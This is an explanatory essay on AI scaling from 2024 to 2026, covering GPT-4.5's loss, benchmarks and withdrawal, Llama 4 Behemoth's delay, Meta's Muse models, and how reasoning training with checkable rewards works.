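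The argument was hard to settle because people meant different things by "a wall". Some meant that loss had stopped falling along the predicted curve, and others that loss was falling as forecast but the models were not becoming much more useful. The leaks were evidence about usefulness, because they described how good Orion seemed to the people who used it and gave no loss figures.

Lee also drew evidence from OpenAI's behaviour. The company had just begun selling a $200-a-month subscription, so it evidently believed that some customers would pay a lot for a strong model. Lee argued that if Orion had been dramatically better than OpenAI's other models, the company would have released it at a high price. He was mostly right, since OpenAI released the model two months later at a high price and it was only somewhat better.

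### A research preview at a high price

On 12 February 2025 Altman announced that Orion would be released as GPT-4.5. Fortune (2025) called this the end of an era because GPT-4.5 would be the last model OpenAI built by the method behind ChatGPT, which was to make each version larger and train it on more data. OpenAI released it on 27 February as a "research preview", at first only to developers and subscribers on the $200 plan. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports Altman's warning that it "won't crush benchmarks".

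Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o, the model most of OpenAI's customers were using. GPT-4.5 was therefore 30 times as expensive for input and 15 times as expensive for output. A request with a 10,000-token document and a 1,000-token reply cost 90 cents with GPT-4.5 and 3.5 cents with GPT-4o.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares the model with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering:

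| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (a school mathematics competition) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (paid freelance programming jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
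| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| MMMU (questions that involve images) | 74.4% | 69.1% | n/a |

GPT-4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o on every test, with an especially large gain on factual questions. It also made up fewer answers, with a hallucination rate on SimpleQA of 37.1% against GPT-4o's 61.8%. The gain on factual questions fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that tests of knowledge depend more on pre-training compute than tests of mathematics do. But o3-mini, which tmychow puts at a fiftieth of GPT-4.5's price, did far better than GPT-4.5 at mathematics and at fixing software.

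OpenAI also asked human testers to compare answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. In three sets of comparisons, the testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers on 56.8% to 63.2% of queries. That is a clear preference, but they did not choose GPT-4.5, the far more expensive model, on about four queries in ten.

Outside tests gave similar results. On the coding tool Aider's programming benchmark, GPT-4.5 scored 45%, almost double GPT-4o's 23.1% but well below the 60% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning. Willison reports these figures in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* and adds that the model felt "weirdly slow".

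In the system card reporting GPT-4.5's safety tests, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the model "is not a frontier model", even though it was the company's largest. It did worse than OpenAI's reasoning models on most of the tests for dangerous skills. METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimated that it could complete tasks of about 30 minutes half the time, which placed it between GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Mowshowitz objected to the claim in *On GPT-4.5* because some of OpenAI's safety commitments apply only to frontier models. OpenAI later deleted the sentence. Until then, the company's largest model had normally also been its most capable, so there had rarely been a need to specify whether "frontier" referred to size or capability.

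OpenAI warned developers in the release post that it might not keep serving GPT-4.5, since it had to balance "supporting current capabilities with building future models". In April 2025 it announced that it would remove the model from its developer service, and it did so in July. Developers could use the cheaper GPT-4.1 instead. Some ChatGPT subscribers kept GPT-4.5 for longer.

### The team's account of the run

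That same month OpenAI released a recorded discussion of the training run between Altman and three of its technical staff, Alex Paino, Amin Tootoonchian and Daniel Selsam (*Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training*, 2025). Work had started about two years earlier, with the goal of a model "10x smarter" than GPT-4. Paino thought they had reached it, but he was measuring by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. The name GPT-4.5 is based on the same measure. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* records OpenAI's convention that each whole GPT number stands for a hundredfold increase, so half a number stands for a tenfold one.

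The run took much longer than planned. It used far more chips than earlier runs, so faults that had been rare became frequent, and the team had started before it had solved every problem it knew about. Engineers found several errors that seemed unrelated, but most came from a single rare bug in the function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, the software library they were using. The speakers described these problems as delays, and none suggested that they had made the finished model worse.

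The OpenAI team was confident that the scaling law had held. According to Lockwood's notes, the method behind the GPT models relies on two regularities. The loss on unseen text falls predictably as a model scales up, and a lower loss brings greater intelligence in ways that are hard to list beforehand. The team measured the loss on OpenAI's internal code, as the company had done for GPT-4. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that the team trusted this measurement more than public benchmarks because training text often contains the benchmark questions or something close to them.

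The team partly agreed with Sutskever about data. They thought the supply of text was becoming a tighter limit than computing power, and that the next large gains would need methods that learn more from each page.

Outsiders can't check the claim that the loss matched its forecast. OpenAI published a chart of predicted and actual loss when it released GPT-4, but not for GPT-4.5. The speakers had also spent two years on the project and had reasons to defend it.

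### The loss, published late

Some of the missing evidence became available in November and December 2026, when Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models and Kaplan compared them with scores on Anthropic's AECI, which combines benchmarks into a single scale.

| | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The loss fell by 0.028, or about 3%. GPT-4o assigned the correct next token a probability of 40.5% on average (a geometric mean), and GPT-4.5 assigned it 41.6%. This small difference compounds with length, so over 100 tokens of code, GPT-4.5 assigns the correct text about 16 times the probability that GPT-4o does.

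By OpenAI's standards at the time, GPT-4.5's fall in pre-training loss was good. Cotra and Denain estimate that the loss of the company's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. By that estimate, GPT-4.5 delivered about 15 months of progress only nine months after GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2, which came almost three years after GPT-4, had a base model with nearly the same loss as GPT-4's, and that GPT-5.5 was the one that scored close to GPT-4.5.

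OpenAI admits that the test set behind these figures is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. OpenAI also changed its token vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort comparisons with GPT-4, so GPT-4o is a safer baseline.

OpenAI has not disclosed the compute for either model, so it is unclear whether the 0.028 fall in loss is as much as a scaling law predicts. For this reason, Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute. If GPT-4.5 used ten times the effective compute of GPT-4o, the 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, which has an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, would predict a fall from 0.904 to about 0.81. The actual fall was less than a third of the predicted one.

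But the loss has a floor, and the exponent depends on where it is. The floor must be below 0.732, because an unreleased OpenAI model reached that loss in November 2026. If it is 0.70, GPT-4.5 removed about 14% of the reducible loss, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.064. If it is 0.50, GPT-4.5 removed 7%, and the exponent is 0.031. GPT-4o also benefited from better methods than GPT-4, so GPT-4.5's increase in effective compute over GPT-4o was probably less than tenfold, which would make the exponents larger. The result is compatible with a scaling law that has fairly small returns, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether OpenAI had fitted that law.

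### Why it disappointed

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of scaling since before ChatGPT, thought that the law had failed. Two weeks before the release, he wrote in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall* that Orion had evidently "never met the expectations so-called scaling laws had implied". He inferred this from the name, since OpenAI would surely have named the model GPT-5 if it had been a great success. On release day, he called the model "mostly a nothing burger" in *Hot take* and added that scaling "is not a physical law".

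Marcus is right that the scaling law is not a physical law, and a fitted curve can break at any scale. But the loss figures give his claim little support, because GPT-4.5's loss fell faster than OpenAI's trend. The model's name is mixed evidence. Seetharaman's report that Orion was meant to be GPT-5 supports his claim, but by the convention that each whole version number means a hundredfold increase in compute, a tenfold run would be called GPT-4.5 however well it went. Marcus also pointed out that Nvidia's shares fell 8.48% that day, but Nvidia had published its quarterly results the evening before, so the fall may have had nothing to do with OpenAI.

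Marcus has a stronger case when he writes that it was a myth that anyone could predict a system's performance just from its data and parameters. If "performance" means how well a model does a particular job, most of the evidence supports him, and OpenAI seems to have been surprised too. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You of Epoch AI believes the company judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and regarded this as "a big disaster".

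Others replied that the law had held and that its returns had always been small. Gwern argues in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that a result is bad news only if it is worse than the known power laws predict. This is the right test, but most commentators couldn't apply it in early 2025 because they had neither a forecast of GPT-4.5's loss nor the loss itself. The 2026 figures are consistent with Gwern's view but don't prove it.

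tmychow tried to apply a similar test to benchmarks, plotting GPT-4.5's results against a curve on which scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute. They landed roughly on it, a little above in some areas and a little below in others, according to a summary in TBPN Digest's *Pre-training isn't dead* (2025). This is useful evidence that GPT-4.5 was no worse than earlier models had led people to expect. It is looser evidence than a loss forecast, though, because there were few earlier models of comparable size to draw the curve from, and because benchmark scores also depend on post-training.

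Post-training is at the centre of the third explanation, that GPT-4.5 was a good base model without reasoning training. OpenAI presented it this way at the release. It described pre-training and reasoning as two separate directions for scaling, and it expected models like GPT-4.5 to become "an even stronger foundation" for reasoning later. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* illustrates the imbalance with about $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training and $2 million for its post-training. (The first figure is well below Seetharaman's half a billion per run, and both are estimates from outside.)

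The scores fit this explanation well. GPT-4.5 lost to o3-mini mainly on tests that reward extended reasoning, such as competition mathematics. o3, a later reasoning model whose base model had a loss of about 0.902, scored 149 on the AECI, 12 points above GPT-4.5. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, by the researcher Nathan Lambert, likewise concluded at the time that pre-training would keep scaling but would not bring the same breakthroughs by itself.

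Nobody outside OpenAI knows how good GPT-4.5 would have been with the same post-training. tmychow argues that reinforcement learning works better on larger base models, so GPT-4.5 with that training would be better than o3. Epoch AI's explanation for why OpenAI did not release such a version is that heavy post-training on a model that size would have taken too long and used too much of the compute it needed for experiments. OpenAI focused on reasoning in smaller models instead, and it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

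The last explanation is that GPT-4.5 cost too much to serve. OpenAI said its price was high because the model was "very large and compute-intensive". The price alone doesn't prove a high cost, since a company short of chips may charge more to reduce demand, but the early withdrawal suggests that the model was expensive to run. Expense alone can't explain the disappointment, because customers do pay for expensive models that can do something cheaper ones can't, as Lee argued in December 2024. GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4o at nearly everything, but there was no common job that only GPT-4.5 could do.

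### The gain that was missing

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss and better average scores, but many people had expected another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By OpenAI's own numbering, they should have expected less, because GPT-4.5 was a tenfold increase in compute and the earlier leap was a hundredfold one. A tenfold increase is half as large on the logarithmic scale that scaling laws use. Part of the improvement users saw after GPT-3 also came from training the model to follow instructions, whereas they compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, which already had that training and two years of other improvements.

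GPT-4.5 did not have the clear lead over smaller models that a customer or investor could fairly have expected. On the public version of the index, Epoch AI lists it as the best non-reasoning model of its day, with a score between 136 and 140. The previous record was 135.8, by Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model that Google had released the same month. GPT-4o, nine months older, had 128.8. Better methods had given Google's small model most of the gain that OpenAI got from scale, and reasoning training had given o3-mini a larger gain on the problems where customers could most easily see the improvement.

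Altman's "Three Observations" appeared in the same month as GPT-4.5. The model fits his claim about intelligence much better than his claim about super-exponential value, since a tenfold increase in scale brought only a modest rise in intelligence. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's revenue, but a company does not usually withdraw a model that earns more from its chips than other uses would. If a tenfold increase in training cost must bring in roughly ten times the revenue, as in Amodei's example, GPT-4.5 almost certainly fell far short.

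## Llama 4 Behemoth and other large models that were held back

OpenAI sold GPT-4.5 for a few months before withdrawing it. In the same spring, Meta announced a very large model called Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released. Reporters had heard of similar trouble at Google and Anthropic some months earlier. Meta, Google and Anthropic disclosed little about these models, so much of the evidence comes from unnamed employees.

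### What Meta announced

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and previewed Behemoth, which was still in training. All three are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, called the active parameters. The table compares them with the largest Llama 3 model. Behemoth's figures come from Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). The token counts for Scout and Maverick come from *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey with almost the same title. The last column is the product of active parameters, tokens and six.

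| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Approximate compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Llama 3 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 288 billion | nearly 2 trillion | over 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10^25 |

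Scaling laws did not predict a dramatic improvement from Behemoth, which used only about 1.4 times the raw compute of the largest Llama 3. With an exponent of 0.1, that increase removes only 3% of the reducible loss. Meta says a mixture of experts gives a better model for the same compute, so the effective increase was larger. If the design made each operation three times as effective, which is a guess, the loss reduction would be about 13%.

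Meta announced that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several math and science tests, including GPQA. These were early results from an unfinished model that outsiders could not test, and Meta claimed leading scores only among non-reasoning models. The same early version trailed OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Like GPT-4.5, Behemoth was strong for a model without extended reasoning but behind models that had it.

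### The delay

In May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release. Its sources, as summarised in RTÉ's *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model*, said the internal target had moved from April to June and then to "fall or later". They also said that engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly, and that some staff doubted it improved enough on earlier versions to justify a release. Nusca (2025), in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, points out that Meta had never publicly committed to a date.

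In July the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of weak internal results. Testing then stopped when Meta set up a new Superintelligence Lab, according to Business Ghana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness — that may be changing*. *Meta's superintelligence lab considers shift to closed AI model* (2025) reports that senior members of the lab, including Meta's new chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had discussed dropping Behemoth and building a closed model instead. Meta confirmed much less. A spokesperson said that its position on open source was "unchanged" and that in the past it had not released everything it developed.

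According to these reports, Behemoth did not show the clear gain in ability over earlier Llama models that was expected. None of the reports gave a loss figure, so they don't show whether the run's loss was higher than a fitted scaling curve predicted.

Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, blame four things for the trouble:

- **Attention in blocks.** Attention is the mechanism that lets a model use earlier text when it predicts the next token, and its cost rises with the square of the text's length. Meta saved computation by dividing the text into blocks, so in most layers a token at the start of a block could not see what came before. This hurts a model that must reason over a long passage. Meta lacked the tests that would have exposed the flaw early.
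- **A change of routing.** At first each expert (a group of parameters) chose which tokens to process, which keeps all the experts equally busy but works badly when a model writes one token at a time. Partway through, Meta switched to letting each token choose its experts. The model ended up worse than one trained the second way throughout.
- **A change of data.** Meta moved from public web collections to text from its own web crawler during the run, and had difficulty cleaning it and removing duplicates.
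- **Untested choices.** Researchers disagreed about direction, and some design decisions went into the large run without separate experiments to check them.

The analysts' account may be wrong about the details, but if it is roughly right, Behemoth is poor evidence against scaling laws. A law fitted to small runs forecasts a large run that uses the same recipe, and Meta changed both the design and the data along the way. The block problem could also have seriously damaged reasoning while barely affecting the average loss, because most tokens sit well inside a block.

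### A teacher for smaller models

Meta had presented Behemoth from the start as a teacher for its other models. Training a smaller model, the student, on a teacher's outputs is called distillation. Ordinary training text shows only the token that actually comes next, whereas a teacher gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If the text reads "she picked up the phone", the teacher might give "phone" 30%, "book" 15% and "child" 5%, so the student also learns which other words would have been reasonable. Maverick learned from both the real text and Behemoth's probabilities, and Meta varied the balance between them during training.

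A prediction takes about two operations per active parameter, so running Behemoth as a teacher over Maverick's 22 trillion training tokens would take 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly six times as much as training Maverick. Meta avoided most of this computation by distilling during Behemoth's pre-training, when Behemoth had to make predictions anyway. The company needed extra predictions only for text that it added for Maverick later.

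Maverick performed well for its size. With about a seventeenth of the training compute of the largest Llama 3, it scored higher before post-training on both MMLU-Pro (62.9% against 61.6%) and a set of mathematics problems (61.2% against 53.5%). Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* gives it an ECI of 132, between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Meta credits the teacher with "substantial quality improvements", but it published no version of Maverick trained without one, and the design and data had also changed. Patel and colleagues think the teacher's weaknesses also limited the students, since neither was the best model of its size.

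Whether Behemoth saved more compute than its training used depends on how heavily people used its students. Suppose that without it Meta would have needed 34 billion active parameters (an invented figure) to match Maverick's 17 billion. Each token that Maverick processes then saves about 34 billion operations, and the saving equals Behemoth's training compute after 1.5 quadrillion tokens. That is 1.5 million tokens for each of a billion users, or about a year at 4,000 tokens a day. A company with Meta's audience could reach that, though models rarely stay in use for long. Meta also gave the students away, so part of the saving went to other companies that ran them.

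Behemoth can fairly be called a failed product, since Meta had set internal dates for its release, but the training run may have been worth some or all of its cost. Counting only released models misses that value and understates the compute behind a small model such as Maverick. However, a company with a disappointing large model has an incentive to describe it as a teacher for smaller models, and outsiders can rarely check how much those models gained. Meta's description is more credible because it came before the reports of trouble.

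### The leaderboard score

Meta also had to explain the LMArena score it advertised when it announced Maverick. LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Maverick's advertised score of 1417 was good enough for second place, but it belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model that Meta released for download. The released model ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

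LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The experimental model wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted for style, the model's rank fell from second to fifth, so style explained some of its success. LMArena changed its rules and wrote that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

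Meta replied that it was experimenting with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds that the leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that the name Meta submitted included the word "Experimental". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied a separate allegation that Meta had trained the models on test questions. He said users had noticed uneven quality because some services had not yet set the models up properly.

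*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had also privately tested 27 variants on the leaderboard before the release. A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best score tends to get a score that is too high, even if the versions are equally good. If 27 equally good models each received a rating with a typical error of 10 points, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points above the true value. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta, but that does not affect the statistical argument.

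Tuning of this kind can raise a score without any improvement in the base model.

### Muse Spark and the scaling ladder

Meta rebuilt its AI organisation after Llama 4. In June 2025 it paid more than $14 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Wang, to lead the new lab (MediaPost, *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models*). It offered researchers from rival companies packages typically worth $200 million over four years, according to Patel and colleagues. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reports that by December Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was taking part in day-to-day work on a model that customers would pay for.

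The lab released its first model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) claims that the new pre-training method reaches the same capabilities as Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute". Meta trained a series of small models, fitted a scaling law to them, and used it to estimate how much compute the new method needed to reach a given level of performance. A tenfold gain in efficiency lowers the loss as much as using ten times more compute with the old method.

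Taken literally, the claim means Meta could match Maverick with about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Part of the gain may come from the choice of comparison. Maverick trained on about 1,300 tokens per active parameter, far beyond the compute-optimal amount, so a compute-optimal model could reach the same loss with less compute even without better methods. But Maverick's compute also leaves out its teacher's, and including it would make the new method look better. Meta did not explain how it treated either factor. *Life After Llama* notes that Meta also kept Muse Spark's parameter count, architecture and training data secret.

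The finished model was good but did not lead the field. *Life After Llama* puts it fourth on Artificial Analysis's index of benchmarks. In *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) found that it trailed two open Chinese models, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most tests. They argued that Meta's rate of improvement mattered more than where it started.

Meta described its scaling as predictable in three areas: pre-training, reinforcement learning, and the computation a model does before it answers. The evidence is strongest for pre-training, where Meta fitted a law to several models. For reinforcement learning, it showed that Muse Spark's success rate rose by roughly equal amounts each time the number of training steps grew by the same factor, and that accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks outside the training set. These results are encouraging, but Meta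 did not present a forecast it had made before the run. The results for computation before answering were less regular. Meta penalised long reasoning during training, and on some tests, including a mathematics competition, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then abruptly learned to solve problems in far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its reasoning again. Meta called this a "phase transition", which fits poorly with its description of the scaling as predictable.

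Meta calls its plan a "scaling ladder", in which each model tests the methods before the company commits to a larger one (Fortune, 2026). Patel and colleagues thought Behemoth lacked much the same discipline. A careful ladder would let Meta discover a bad design or a dirty dataset on a run it could afford to repeat.

In October 2026, Meta's *Muse Wonder* compared the company's new model, Muse Wonder Full, with the smaller Muse Spark 1.3. It plotted each model's score on the kinds of task Meta had targeted in post-training against its score on tasks Meta had not targeted. At the same score on the targeted tasks, the larger model did better on the others, which Meta attributes to its larger and stronger base model. If that is right, popular benchmarks understate the benefit of a bigger pre-training run, because developers tune their models for those benchmarks. The evidence is only suggestive,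 because the comparison involves just two models, which probably differed in more than size. Meta also plans to use Muse Wonder to develop specialised models for a wider public, much as it used Behemoth, but this time customers can buy the large model as well.

### Gemini and Claude 3.5 Opus

The reports about Google and Anthropic came out in November 2024, alongside the first leaks about Orion, the future GPT-4.5. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, unnamed Google employees described disappointing results from the next version of Gemini, whose abilities were improving more slowly than they had expected despite more data and computing power. The employees gave no loss figures or benchmark scores, and the article includes no response from Google. By April 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro was first on LMArena and ahead of Behemoth on Meta's own chosen tests. Google had recovered within months,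 although its gains could have come from reasoning training as much as from pre-training.

The complaint about Claude 3.5 Opus, planned as the largest of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models, was different. Its release date had slipped, and anonymous sources said it had not performed as well as expected for its size and cost. A model can match its loss forecast and still be poor value for money. Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus. Amodei replied publicly that he saw no sign of gains levelling off, but he was talking about scaling in general and did not address the claim about this model.

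Outsiders speculated that Anthropic had kept Claude 3.5 Opus private and used it as a teacher for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its mid-sized model. This is the best-known theory of how Opus might have repaid its cost, but according to Epoch AI, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, denied that any larger or more expensive model had played a part in Sonnet's training. Meta, by contrast, openly confirmed that it used Behemoth as a teacher.

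Training a large model also takes up chips that a company needs for other work. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated for the publication Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months in 2025, which he thought "would be pretty irresponsible". The same chips could serve paying customers, run experiments, or train a smaller model to reason, which at the time offered comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. A company can therefore hold back a large model, or decide not to train one, even when its scaling law's predictions are accurate.

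## Reasoning training: from GPT-4o to o3 and GPT-5

While developing GPT-4.5, OpenAI was also training smaller models to reason at length before answering. It previewed the first of these, o1, in September 2024 and released a stronger one, o3, in April 2025. The prediction losses OpenAI published in November 2026 show that the base models behind o1 and o3 predicted text about as well as GPT-4o's did, although the finished models were far more capable.

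### Equal loss, higher scores

In December 2026 Kaplan compared each model's loss with its score on the AECI, Anthropic's internal scale that combines many benchmarks, and did the same for three of Anthropic's own models. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article.

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
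| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses are not comparable because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 22 points. Over 100 tokens of code, that drop makes the correct text about 1.2 times as probable. GPT-4.5's drop in loss makes it 16 times as probable, but its score rose by only 10 points.

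Anthropic released the three Claude models between June 2024 and February 2025. Their losses are equal to three decimal places, which suggests that they shared the same or nearly the same base model. Claude 3.6, an October 2024 update to 3.5, gained 2.9 points. Claude 3.7 gained another 7.6 and was the first Claude that could reason at length before answering.

Ranking OpenAI's models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 above o3, but the AECI ranks o3 higher. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss is a guide to the least a model can do but not to the most. A low loss therefore reliably indicates a fairly capable model, while a higher loss reveals little about how much later training might improve the model. This is a rule of thumb, since a developer can post-train a good base model badly.

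The ranking depends partly on what the index contains. GPT-4.5 did far better than o3-mini on short factual questions, so an index of such questions would favour the larger model. The AECI also belongs to Anthropic, and Kaplan was using it to argue that loss alone is a poor basis for limits on AI development. But a gap of 22 points at almost equal loss is hard to explain by the choice of benchmarks, and the reasoning models also did better on OpenAI's tests of mathematics and software repair.

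Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. *Don't Worry About the Vase* goes further, concluding from OpenAI's curve that post-training and the shift to reasoning produced almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025, apart from GPT-4.5's greater size.

### Training on problems that a program can check

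The kind of reinforcement learning behind these gains uses problems with answers that a computer can verify, such as a sum with a known result or a program that must pass a set of tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published their procedures in full, but researchers at Meta and several universities have described a typical one. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. One cycle of their standard set-up goes like this:

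1. The model writes 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, or 768 attempts in all. An attempt can contain up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. For each problem, the program subtracts the average reward of the 16 attempts from the reward of each attempt. If 4 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct attempts get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
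4. The training program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in attempts with positive values more probable and those in attempts with negative values less probable.
5. The updated model starts on the next problems. Long runs repeat the cycle thousands of times.

The program strengthens whatever reasoning ended in a correct answer, without any example of good reasoning to copy. If a model succeeds more often when it checks its work or tries a second approach, the training makes both more common, and the attempts tend to get longer. Khatri and colleagues had to cut off overlong attempts by inserting a message that time was up.

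If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every value in the third step is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs problems that the current model solves some of the time. Khatri and colleagues left out problems where every attempt had the same result when they calculated each adjustment, and they permanently dropped any problem the model solved at least 90% of the time. A model with random settings would almost never solve anything, so developers always start from a pre-trained one. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the useful question is how good the pre-trained model needs to be.

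### A cost in training and a cost in use

In reinforcement learning, writing an attempt takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about 6 more. Pre-training takes only about 6 in total, and the model learns far more from each token. Every token in pre-training comes with a correct answer, while an attempt of up to 14,336 tokens in reinforcement learning receives a single verdict, which carries at most one bit of information. Toby Ord, the philosopher who questioned the shape of OpenAI's loss curve, estimates that reinforcement learning gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pre-training does.

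Developers used little reinforcement learning to train the first reasoning models, so it added little to the compute used for training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, with 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pre-training compute. Ord guesses that the share was nearer 1% for the earliest reasoning models.

Most of the new cost came after release. From the charts OpenAI published with o1, Ord concluded that reinforcement learning somewhat improved answers of the same length, and that it also let the model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, which brought a larger gain. Developers pay for those tokens every time someone asks a question. At GPT-4o's price of $10 per million output tokens, a 500-token reply costs half a cent, and one with 30 times as many tokens costs 15 cents.

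The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 therefore reflects a little more training compute and a lot more compute per answer. The gap would be smaller if both models used the same amount of compute per answer.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. By OpenAI's numbering convention, it should have used about 100 times GPT-4's training compute, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model.

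Epoch AI attributes the decision to the difference in cost between pre-training and post-training. Until about September 2024, most language models used roughly 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With reasoning methods, tripling post-training compute could then improve a model at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. If GPT-4.5's pre-training cost $200 million and its post-training $2 million, the figures Epoch AI uses as an illustration, tripling pre-training would cost another $400 million and tripling post-training another $4 million.

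Epoch AI also estimates that reasoning training lets a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training matches the performance that previously cost $202 million. Epoch AI says the tenfold estimate is rough, relies on limited data, and varies by benchmark.

On this account OpenAI stopped where it did because it lacked time, experiment compute and good problems to train on. Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore scaled post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result. On the public version of the index, GPT-5 scored 150, against 136 to 140 for GPT-4.5. (The AECI is a separate scale.)

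GPT-5 was still expensive to develop, even though its final training run was cheaper. Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, would nearly double in 2025 to about $9 billion.

GPT-5's training compute was also less unusual than it seemed, since most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Over the same period, the compute of the largest runs was growing fivefold a year, or 56-fold in total. Some of those runs, such as Behemoth, never produced a leading model. An investor who chose AI companies by the size of their training runs would have done badly in these years.

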